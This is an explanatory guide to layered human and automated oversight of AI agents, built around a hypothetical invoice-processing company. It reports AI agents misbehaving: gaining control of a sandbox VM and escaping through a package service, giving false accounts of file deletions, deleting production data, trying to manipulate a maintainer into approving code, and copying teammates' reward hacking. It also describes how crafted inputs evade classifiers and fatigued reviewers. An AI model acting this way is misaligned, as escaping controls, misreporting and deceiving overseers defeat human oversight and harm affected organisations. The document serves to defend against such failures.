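On 9 July, an agent at OpenAI gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. The network controls still blocked its attempt to connect to the internet, and it got out only through the package service. If that service had not offered a way around the network controls, controlling the virtual machine would have been much less useful to the agent.

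These doubts are therefore a reason to add other controls to the virtual machine rather than to do without it. They apply most strongly to models told to hack without their usual safeguards. OpenAI found that its production software and standing instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. An invoice agent would normally have such safeguards, but an attacker may craft an invoice to try to defeat them. The company should choose a virtual machine with few features and install security updates promptly. Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding its package service without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks.

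### A control that goes offline

When a check crashes, the system can fail open, which lets actions continue unchecked, or fail closed, which stops them. Coding agents often fail open. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined six popular harnesses. Three left the sandbox for shell commands off by default, one had no such sandbox, and two turned it on by default but offered to rerun a failed command without it. Sandboxes that blocked legitimate work or allowed too much were a factor in 41 of the study's 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Repeated offers to bypass the sandbox also encouraged users to turn it off.

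The payment service should fail closed by processing a request only if the check explicitly passes it. A timeout, an error message or an unreadable reply then blocks the request, just as a refusal would. If the service instead blocked requests only when the check refused them, every request would go through when the check crashed.

A check that keeps running but passes everything is harder to notice than one that crashes. The invoice company's first check normally flags 378 invoices a month, or about 12.6 a day. If invoices arrived evenly around the clock, there would be about a 0.2% chance of 12 hours without a flag, so a gap that long should trigger an alert to staff. Staff can also send the check a known bad invoice every hour and suspend payments if the check passes it.

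Failing closed makes the system less available. Suppose every payment needs four services, each of which works 99% of the time and fails independently. All four are working about 96% of the time, so payments stop for a total of about 1.2 days in a 30-day month. A second copy of each service would help with random crashes, but both copies could fail together if they received the same faulty update.

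Cowork's start-up failures were an example of this drawback. Anthropic responded by moving the agent's main program out of the virtual machine while still running code inside it. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controlled the code's access to files and networks. But the change removed one advantage of the original design, which was that no program outside the virtual machine could grant the agent an exception.

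The invoice company can divide its work in the same way. During an outage, the agent can keep reading invoices and matching them to orders while its payment requests wait in a queue. Delaying about 333 payments by a day will rarely matter if suppliers allow 30 days for payment. Reviewers could not replace the check, because they would need about 20 days to examine 333 invoices carefully.

Staff will still feel pressure to bypass the check when payments are due. The company should decide in advance who can authorise a bypass, for how long and for which payments. For example, the finance director might be allowed to release small payments to accounts that have not changed, for at most four hours. Attackers may also crash the check on purpose to cause a delay or prompt a bypass. If the same invoice crashes the check twice, the harness should set it aside for a person and continue with the others.

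### Damage that nobody can undo

The study of agents and files collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, covering 13 harnesses. Of these, 158 described harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and the rest described weaknesses. Among the cases of harm or attack with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to report disasters than small mishaps, so the 40% figure probably overstates how often ordinary accidents are permanent.

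Agents can't be relied on to report their own failures. In the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on unaware in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. One agent reported no problems right after erasing a file. Users usually noticed at once, but in the cases where it was known whether they noticed, 10% found out later and 8% never found out. A company therefore needs its own monitoring, such as an alert when the number of supplier records falls or when an agent changes far more of them than usual.

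Once somebody notices the failure, staff should first stop the agent and anything else that could overwrite the remaining data. They should copy the damaged system before repairing it, and a person should lead the repair because some agents have invented recovery steps. If the agent leaked a password, the company has to replace it. If money has left the account, the company should call the bank immediately.

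Preparation can make many more actions reversible. One method is to stage changes, holding them separately until a person accepts them. The study's researchers built a file system called YoloFS that does this and also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what the command changed and undo it. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, 99% of the time, and interrupted the user less.

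The user still has to recognise a bad change before accepting it, which people often fail to do. Staging also can't help with effects that have already left the system, such as a sent email or a bank transfer. The invoice company can approximate staging for payments by holding each one for a few hours before sending it.

A backup protects data that staging has missed, but only if the agent cannot damage the backup too. It should be in a separate account, with credentials that the agent and its harness do not hold. The company also has to keep copies for longer than it might take to notice the damage. If it keeps backups for 30 days and discovers a deletion after three months, every remaining copy will lack the deleted records.

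This kind of loss occurred in one of Anthropic's incidents, when Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with the fictional target of the same name and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The affected company did not run the agent, so it could not stage the agent's changes or set limits in its harness. It could protect itself only with its own access controls, logs and backups.

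An organisation can also expose its own production systems by giving an agent too much access. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an outage at Amazon in December 2025 in which an agent had the same full operator access as the engineer who had started it, and destructive actions required no review. Docker sells container software and has an interest in such stories, but it is still a sound precaution to separate the permission to delete production data from the permission to change it.

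Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, can itself cause damage. If the invoice company restores its whole database to yesterday's copy, it also loses today's good work. A log of the old and new values for every change lets staff reverse only the agent's changes. Payments need particular care because restoring the database does not bring back the money. Yesterday's copy would list today's 333 paid invoices as unpaid, and the agent would request payment for them again. Staff should therefore compare the restored records with the bank's list of completed transfers before restarting the agent.

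## Deciding what people should review

The invoice company's controls all send cases to the same few reviewers, who can carefully examine 500 a month, so each case they review displaces another.

Agents add to the load with their own questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention, and notes that a question an agent could have answered itself may delay one that needs the person. In the model, an agent with no other work should decide whether to search again or ask based on how many searches have failed. An agent with other work may do better to ask sooner, presumably because it can continue while it waits, but asking sooner increases the demand on the person.

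### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a case would cause harm, *L* the loss if it does, *d* the chance that the reviewer stops it, and *c* the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With a review, the company pays *c* and still suffers the loss whenever the reviewer misses a harmful case, so the expected cost is *c* + *pL*(1 − *d*). The review is therefore worthwhile when:

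*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

The decision to have people review payments should account for the reviewer's time, the delay to good payments and the trouble caused by wrongly rejecting some of them.

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and costs €10, and reviewers stop 60% of bad cases. A typical wrong payment costs €500, while a payment to a fraudster's account costs €20,000. Suppose also that 120 of the 9,622 invoices that pass the first check are for payment to a new account, and that these include all eight crafted invoices that got through.

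| Type of case | Chance of harm | Loss | Expected saving from a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged invoice | 48% | €500 | €144 |
| Unflagged invoice with new bank details | 6.7% | €20,000 | €800 |
| Any other unflagged invoice | 0.2% | €500 | €0.63 |

An unflagged invoice with new bank details is much less likely to be bad than a flagged one, but reviewing it saves over five times as much. Reviewing the other unflagged invoices costs more than it saves.

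By the same rule, review is the wrong remedy when the reviewer is unlikely to catch the error. A reviewer without the warehouse's delivery records has almost no chance of noticing that the goods never arrived, so *d* is close to zero and the review saves almost nothing, however large the sum.

The rule treats cases as separate, but some errors spread through later actions that nobody reviews. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models this spread, assuming that all actions are identical and that reviewed actions do no harm. If errors don't spread, it is best to review every action when the expected harm from an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. If errors do spread, some review is worthwhile even when the expected harm is below that cost. In one example, the best share of actions to review is about a fifth when the expected harm is about a third of the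 review cost, and about 92% when it is 80% of the cost.

Those shares depend on how fast errors are assumed to spread. At the invoice company, a misread total affects only one invoice, but a wrong supplier record can affect every later payment to that supplier, so the company should count all of those payments in *L*.

### Ranking cases when time runs out

If more cases pass the test than reviewers can handle, the company should rank them by *p* × *L* × *d* per minute of review. A ten-minute review that saves €100 (€10 a minute) should therefore come before an hour-long review that saves €300 (€5 a minute).

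Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, use nearly the same formula. They multiply the chance that an answer is wrong by how easily someone could correct it and by its impact, then divide by the cost of review. They note that this ranking is only approximate when reviews vary in length. Finding the best set of cases for a fixed number of hours is the knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about fitting the most value into limited space. The ranking should come close to the best set when each review takes a tiny part of the month.

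Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with a limit of 144 reviews. Almost all the answers selected for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by review value. But only about 43 of those chosen by risk could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 102 of those chosen by review value.

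The test had no human reviewers, and the researchers set how correctable each type of error was. The better ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because those were often hard to correct. When a severe case has a low *d*, a company should find better evidence for the reviewer or set a fixed limit that doesn't depend on a reviewer, rather than let the case drop down the list.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) ranks cases by how much a person's likely response would improve the final decision. Under one way of valuing decisions, this ranking beat one that considered the stakes but ignored what the person could add, at every review budget from 5% to 50% of cases. It had no consistent advantage in a control condition. Sending a reviewer a case because the model is uncertain is therefore of little use if the reviewer is unlikely to know better.

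### Why attackers change the rule

The company can estimate *p* for a misread total from past invoices, but an attacker who crafts an invoice can lower the estimate by making the invoice look ordinary. In the example, reviewing new bank details is not worth €10 once the estimated chance of fraud falls below 0.083%. An attacker who can push a classifier's score below that level avoids review, although the possible loss is still €20,000.

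The consequences of an action should therefore count for more than how suspicious it looks. The amount, the destination and whether the bank can recall the money are much harder to disguise than intent. For each type of action that an attacker would want, the company can set a minimum value of *p* that no score can lower. With a minimum of 1%, reviewing a change of bank details would save an expected €120, so the company would always review it.

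If the company ranks invoices by consequence alone and reviews every one above €5,000, an attacker can send one for €4,900. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Get Your Workload in Order*, using data that included access logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. On a working day, staff there opened patient records about 1.8 million times, which set off more than 30,000 alerts, far more than the privacy officers could investigate.

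They modelled the choice of alerts as a game in which the auditor commits to a policy and attackers, knowing the policy, choose the most profitable target or do not attack. The auditor does best by randomly varying which types of alert come first and limiting the time spent on each type. Calculating the best policy exactly is impractical even for a simplified version of the game, but their approximate method outperformed simpler ones on the hospital data and on a set of credit card applications. The model assumes that the auditor knows what each attack is worth to the attacker, which a real company can only guess.

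A company can apply the main idea without solving the game. Suppose it reviews a random 5% of the invoices in some group, and reviewers stop 60% of the fraudulent ones they see. A single fraudulent invoice has a 97% chance of getting through, but the chance that 20 all get through is about 54%. Random review is a reasonable defence against repeated small frauds but a poor one against a single large fraud, so large or irreversible actions need review every time.

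### A model of tiring reviewers

So far *d* has been constant, but reviewers tend to miss more as cases accumulate. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a June 2026 paper by the independent researcher Emre Turan, simulates this decline. A program called a guard scores each action that an agent proposes, lets the low-risk ones run, and escalates the rest to one reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is:

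max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

The reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of a correct review by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. By Turan's own labels, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should be blocked. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model, Claude Haiku, scored the others. The simulation then varied how much the guard escalated:

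| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through if everything was escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating too few actions lets dangerous ones run without review, but escalating too many tires the reviewer, so more oversight can make the system less safe.

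Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. With a capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% kept the success rate at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions. The comparison somewhat favours the second guard because it assumes that the malicious action reaches the reviewer, and a guard that escalates less will also miss more malicious actions.

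These results come from a model, and no human reviewers took part. Turan acknowledges that the finding follows directly from the assumption that reviewers get steadily worse. The percentages come from one small set of actions labelled by one person. Three reviewer personas played by a language model agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, and human reviewers might agree more or less than that.

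Anthropic's study of planted commands supports the assumption that reviewers' attention declines, but contradicts the assumption that they start out perfect. Its testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. A company should measure how its own reviewers' accuracy changes with their workload before deciding how much to escalate to them.

### What to do when the queue is full

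The simulated guard can only allow an action or escalate it immediately, but a supplier payment can also wait until the next day, when the reviewers have rested. The invoice company should therefore treat 500 reviews as a limit and hold any payments beyond that, rather than ask reviewers to work faster or let the payments through unreviewed.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends limiting each reviewer's load over a given period, with a separate limit for each level of risk. When the load exceeds a limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or get more reviewers. Useful warning signs include the age of the oldest case in the queue, approvals per hour, and how often reviewers overrule the agent.

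*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that the agent's mandate limit how often it may escalate. Exceeding that limit would either narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. Narrowing is usually better, because a second approver doubles the attention needed when attention is already short. If the invoice company receives 200 strange invoices from one sender, the harness should suspend that sender and pass the whole batch to a reviewer as one case.

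### The invoice company's last 120 reviews

The first check flags 378 invoices, which leaves about 120 of the month's 500 reviews. The company can spend them in very different ways:

| How the company spends 120 reviews | Crafted invoices reviewed (of 8) | Crafted invoices stopped, if *d* is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| At random among the 9,622 unflagged invoices | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| On the 120 with changed bank details | 8 | 4.8 |

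The random reviews would also cover, on average, about 0.25 of the 20 remaining ordinary errors. The targeted reviews cover about 80 times as many crafted invoices because they check a step the attacker has to take to redirect the money.

That result depends heavily on assuming that all eight crafted invoices ask for a new account. If only two did, the same 120 reviews would stop about one crafted invoice. The 60% is also uncertain. It matches the share of overreaching actions that people stopped in the step-by-step approval study, but a reviewer who phones the supplier on the number already on file should do better than one who only reads the request.

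The company should reserve time for the 120 changes to bank details before it starts on the flags. If false alarms rose enough to fill the reviewers' time, a team that worked through the flags first would never reach those changes.

The company also needs time for 20 planted errors and 20 random reviews, perhaps among invoices from recently approved suppliers, which would bring the total to 538. It could make room by returning the 38 smallest flagged invoices to their suppliers and asking for corrected copies. Some suppliers would be annoyed, but the company would not pay an invoice that nobody had checked.

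### Four ways to divide oversight

*Approval before an irreversible act* is the only one of the four methods that relies on a person to prevent each loss. Reid and colleagues would use it when an action is irreversible, high-impact, external or new, or when the system has low confidence about it, and would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. However, approval can become a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that an agent whose requests always get approved is more autonomous than its settings indicate. It suggests checking how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject requests, and whether the screen shows the action's consequence.

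A long task may also need checkpoints before its final step. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate how far apart these can be. If each step is correct with probability *p* when the earlier steps were correct, and the company wants a whole stretch to be correct with probability at least τ, the stretch can be at most ln τ / ln *p* steps long, rounded down. (Here *p* is the chance of success, not of harm.) If steps are 95% reliable and the target is 50%, the limit is 13 steps, so a 100-step task needs eight checkpoints. A single review at the end would give a reviewer fewer chances to make a mistake, but it would come too late to prevent an irreversible action, so Li and colleagues also require a check before each of those.

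*Sampling afterwards* lets reviewers work without hurry and shows how often the agent goes wrong, but any damage has already happened by the time they look. It suits actions that staff can easily reverse, such as filing an invoice under the wrong department. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) proposes a tiered scheme for research done by AI agents. Automated checks would cover every result, and people would review random samples, flagged items and all high-stakes claims. Agents with a long record of verified work in a field would get lighter review. That is sensible for ordinary errors, but a patient attacker can also build up a good record, so a supplier's clean history should not exempt it from checks on a new bank account.

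*Live supervision* means that a person watches the agent and interrupts it when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can do this well, because agents produce long, dense records faster than anyone can follow. Interruption also has to be quick. ISACA's *RSA 2026* reports a poll in which 56% of respondents did not know how fast they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% believed they could do it within an hour. If the invoice company took an hour, about 14 more invoices would go through. The company already plans to hold every payment for a few hours, which would also give staff time to stop those payments. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring the whole handover, including how long the person takes to gain competent control and what the agent does in the meantime.

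*Review of plans or policies* saves the most attention, since one decision can cover thousands of actions. The finance director might spend a morning each quarter reviewing the payment ceiling, the approved suppliers and the rules for escalation. A mistake in a policy can affect thousands of actions, so reviewing a policy deserves more time than reviewing any single payment. A plan is weaker protection than a policy if nothing forces the agent to follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers assume a coding agent will do what its plan describes. The harness should enforce the approved plan and escalate any departure from it.

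### Should people keep deciding?

Some specialists want a person to decide on every consequential action. Sarginson (2026), in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, calls for human authorization that others can verify. ISACA describes an emerging model in which an agent must stop and get a person's cryptographic signature before it transfers money, deploys code or opens sensitive data. The signature proves who approved the action, but not that they understood it.

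Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, because nobody can list them all, so a person has to judge the agent's behaviour while it works. Li and colleagues add that two runs of a system can leave identical records although only one of them still serves the intended goal. Telling them apart takes information from outside the record, as with the genuine and forged email approvals discussed earlier.

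That argument supports only limited human review. Li and colleagues accept that a program, once people have validated it, can supply the outside information and do the routine checking. They reserve for people the authority to set and change the system's goals and standards. At the invoice company, the finance director would stay in charge of payment policy, but nobody would have to approve 10,000 payments.

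Others would give the agent less authority, so that fewer of its actions need a decision. One reason is speed. Witts (2026), in *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*, quotes Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSousa, as saying that human approval is too slow for many defensive tasks during an attack by AI agents. This is a good argument for letting software block an intruder immediately, but it hardly applies to an invoice due in 30 days. A more general problem is the number of agents. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that large companies will run thousands of them.

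An incident at the UK AI Security Institute provides firmer evidence. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, reports that the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and that in ten of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The sandbox allowed more than the institute had meant to authorise, so the agents did not need to escape it. In one case, an agent tried to manipulate the maintainer of an open-source project into approving its code. Evidently, an agent may try to obtain human approval by deception. A security specialist quoted in SC Media's *Black Hat* calls the remedy "least agency", which means limiting what an agent can do by itself as well as what it can access.

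Narrowing an agent's authority makes it less useful, and often someone else still has to make the decision. If the invoice company barred its agent from proposing new bank details, suppliers would still change banks and staff would still have to make the same 120 phone calls. But an agent restricted to paying known accounts could process the other invoices with much less supervision.

Many practitioners combine the two approaches. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders want both task-specific permissions and human oversight of high-risk actions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about *d*, the chance that a reviewer stops a bad case. If tests with planted errors show that a company's reviewers stop 90% of bad requests, approval is a strong control. If the reviewers stop 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, the company is better off removing the permission. In either case,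 companies should limit agents' authority first, because limits reduce the loss from every action, including those nobody reviews.

Reid and colleagues would also reserve a share of decisions for people simply to keep reviewers engaged and in practice.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will make human oversight compulsory for some systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of that part of the AI Act, covers systems that the act classes as high-risk. Their providers must design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

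- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The article does not require a person to approve each action. Its most specific rule requires two competent people to separately confirm any match made by remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

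Under Article 26(2), the organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the online guide *EU AI Act human oversight*. The guide also warns that a stop button can leave a system in an unsafe state. For example, if staff stopped the invoice agent after it made a payment but before it recorded the payment, it might pay the same invoice again after a restart.

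These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) gives analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The new date for Annex III uses is 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products already regulated by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

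An agent that pays suppliers probably falls outside both lists, but one that screened the same company's job applicants would fall under Annex III. Its owner could not comply just by naming someone to approve its decisions. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a critic who says too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". Mitchell and colleagues similarly object that such rules describe what overseers must do but barely address whether they realistically can. A company that receives 10,000 applications a month and has time to read 500 would have to answer that question before calling its oversight effective.

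## Testing whether the layers work together

A control that does well in its own test may add little protection, because it may miss the same cases as the other controls. The company therefore has to test its controls together as well as separately.

### When miss rates can be multiplied

The chance that a crafted invoice gets past all three of the company's controls is:

P(check misses it) × P(reviewer misses it, if the check did) × P(payment service pays it, if both missed it)

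A test on all crafted invoices measures only the first of these. The company has to measure the second on the invoices that the check let through, and the third on those that reviewers then approved.

Each month, 80% of the ten crafted invoices pass the check. Suppose reviewers miss 40% of those, and the payment service pays 5% of what reviewers approve. The 5% figure assumes that the invoices are meant to redirect money to a new account, since a false bill from an approved supplier would satisfy the payment service's rules.

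The 40% might come from a test in which reviewers didn't know the check's result. At work they know that the check found nothing wrong, and if they trust it they might miss 90%. Someone might also misconfigure the payment service so that it stops nothing. At €20,000 for each fraudulent payment, the monthly results are:

| Situation | Pass the check | Pass review | Paid | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
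| Controls work as measured | 8 | 3.2 | 0.16 | €3,200 |
| Reviewers trust the check | 8 | 7.2 | 0.36 | €7,200 |
| The payment service also stops nothing | 8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | €144,000 |

The reviewers' trust roughly doubles the loss, and the misconfiguration then multiplies it by 20. The payment service's settings should therefore be tested most often.

The calculation treats the two flagged invoices as stopped, although a flag only sends them to a reviewer. If reviewers miss 40% of those too, the first result rises from 0.16 to 0.20. Counting flags this way can greatly change the results. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a judge model that often referred harmful actions to a person. The model missed 1.4% of harmful actions if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not. Changing how referrals were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions.

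Yang used 560 harmful agent actions to test a set of fixed rules and four judge models, counting referrals as catches in these results:

| Pair of controls | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a model | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Each of the two models missed 59 of the actions (10.5%). But one model missed 29 (49%) of the 59 actions that the other missed. The rules missed only 7 (12%) of the 59 actions that one of the models missed, close to their overall miss rate of 13%.

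*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the general formula for two controls with miss rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>:

joint miss rate = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is zero, the combined miss rate is the product of the individual rates. For Yang's two models, ρ was about 0.43. Adding the second model still halved the number of misses, but the reduction would have been ninefold if ρ were zero.

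The result for rules and models may not carry over to other settings. The rules missed 53% of harmful actions in cloud computing, a setting they were not written to cover. On another team's test set, the pairs of rules and models were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The study also did not test attacks adapted to get past both.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced common-cause failure long before language models. One proposal for making software reliable was to have separate teams write the same program, run all the versions and take the majority's answer. This works best if the versions fail independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

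Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. If failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on about 126 tests. The actual number was 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

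About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all appeared in programs from both universities, so having different teachers and colleagues hadn't prevented them.

The experiment used one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting is useless. Some advocates of the method disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

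*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. On 429 of a million tests, more than one program failed, compared with an expected 115 or so. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

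Voting in groups of three still reduced average failures from 387 per million to 131. Most of the gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times by itself. The worst group of three failed 419 times. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419. Voting evidently removed errors that one program made alone and left those that programs shared.

### Language models that share errors

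Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models from different companies, which suggests that using better models may not solve the problem.

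A majority vote can discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions received a correct answer from at least one of 15 models. The majority vote was correct on 84.3% of them, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel of *n* judges is worth:

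effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

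*SynthAVE* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By Kohli's formula, three judges from one family would be worth about 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families about 1.8. The correlation also depends on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three developers' models had an average correlation of 0.77. The invoice company should therefore measure the correlation on its own invoices before it pays for a second judge.

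### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

Agents can also start failing together because of what they read. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that their code could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

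In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even when the record almost always marked it as rejected. Testing the reviewer alone would have shown a near-perfect control and missed that cheating was still spreading.

Results varied widely with the model and the context the agent started with. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of another model's agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had shown them no cheat.

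These were programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the rates may not apply to invoices. The results still support the company's plan to start a new container for each invoice. That protection would be weaker if the harness gave every agent a list of recently approved payments as examples. Testers should run several agents with the records they would normally share, since testing one agent with an empty record would miss this problem.

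### Shared causes to look for

For each pair of controls, the company should ask what single fault could defeat both.

| Shared cause | What could happen at the invoice company | How to reduce the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | The agent and a judge model misread the same smudged total | Compare the total with the order, using a fixed rule |
| Context | One bad text extraction misleads the agent, the judge and the reviewer | Give the judge and the reviewer the original image |
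| Credentials | A stolen login can both change an account number and approve the payment | Use separate logins for the two jobs |
| Administrator | One person can loosen the check, approve a supplier and raise the payment ceiling | Require a second person for changes to the payment service |
| Summaries by the agent under review | The judge and the reviewer both read the agent's false statement that the supplier confirmed a new account | Show the harness's own record of the call |

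Raftari warns that permissions that look acceptable when reviewed separately can together let an agent bypass the controls. Reviewers might reasonably let the invoice agent propose new bank details and, in a separate review, let it comment on payment requests. With both permissions, the agent can propose a fraudster's account and then tell the payment reviewer that somebody has checked it. Testers should try such combinations, using one login or one false summary at a time, and count how many controls fail.

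### Should rules come first and people last?

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, April 2026) proposes checking an agent's actions with fixed rules first, then classifiers, then a separate language model and finally a person. This order, like that of the company's own checks, leaves less work for the slower stages. In Fokou's tests, rules and classifiers stopped 206 of 280 attacks, a language model stopped 73 and a person stopped the remaining one.

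If every action had to pass every stage, and no stage's result influenced another's, the order of the stages would affect only how much work each one did, not which bad actions got through. In Parallax, however, a rule can approve an action outright and end the checking, so the rates of wrong approval at different stages add up instead of multiplying.

Suppose the rules block 45% of bad actions, wrongly approve 5% and send the other 50% to a model that misses a tenth of them. The share that gets through is 5% + (50% × 10%) = 10%. If the model also checked the actions the rules approved, and missed a tenth of those, the share would be 55% × 10% = 5.5%. Rules should therefore be able to block any action without the model's review, but approve only actions that can do little harm, such as looking up an order.

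Human review is also a poor choice of final check for actions that nobody can undo. The invoice company applies fixed rules before and after human review, and the payment service enforces its limits even on payments that a reviewer has approved. Without those limits, a mistaken approval would go straight to the bank.

Fokou's results are good but need some discounting. In its default configuration, Parallax blocked 277 of the 280 attacks and none of the 50 legitimate actions. A stricter configuration blocked all the attacks but also 18 of the legitimate actions. Fokou had added rules after early tests exposed gaps, so the final results partly measure defences against attacks that were already known. The human replies were simulated, so the tests don't show how well real reviewers would do. The software also gives one warning and keeps running if the classifier isn't installed, although Fokou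 says that every stage fails closed.

### A test plan

The company should run these tests on a copy of its system connected to a fake bank. The review test can use the real queue, as the monthly planted errors do. Managers should set the pass criteria beforehand so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. The criteria below are reasonable starting points.

| Test | What testers do | Pass criterion |
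|---|---|---|
| Each layer alone | Send the same crafted cases to each control with the others switched off, then to the whole system | The whole system meets its target, and the company can explain any large gap from the multiplied rates |
| Informed attackers | Give testers the rules and let each retry 100 times | No unauthorised payment, and an alert by the tenth refusal |
| Seeded review queue | Plant crafted invoices, half of them marked as having passed the check | Reviewers stop at least 60% of each half |
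| Disconnection | Switch off the check, the approval service and the monitors, one at a time and in pairs | No payment without valid approval, and an alert within five minutes |
| Stopping | Tell staff without warning to halt every agent | No new payment leaves after five minutes |
| Restoring | Damage some records and recover them from backups | Records match the originals, and no invoice is paid twice |

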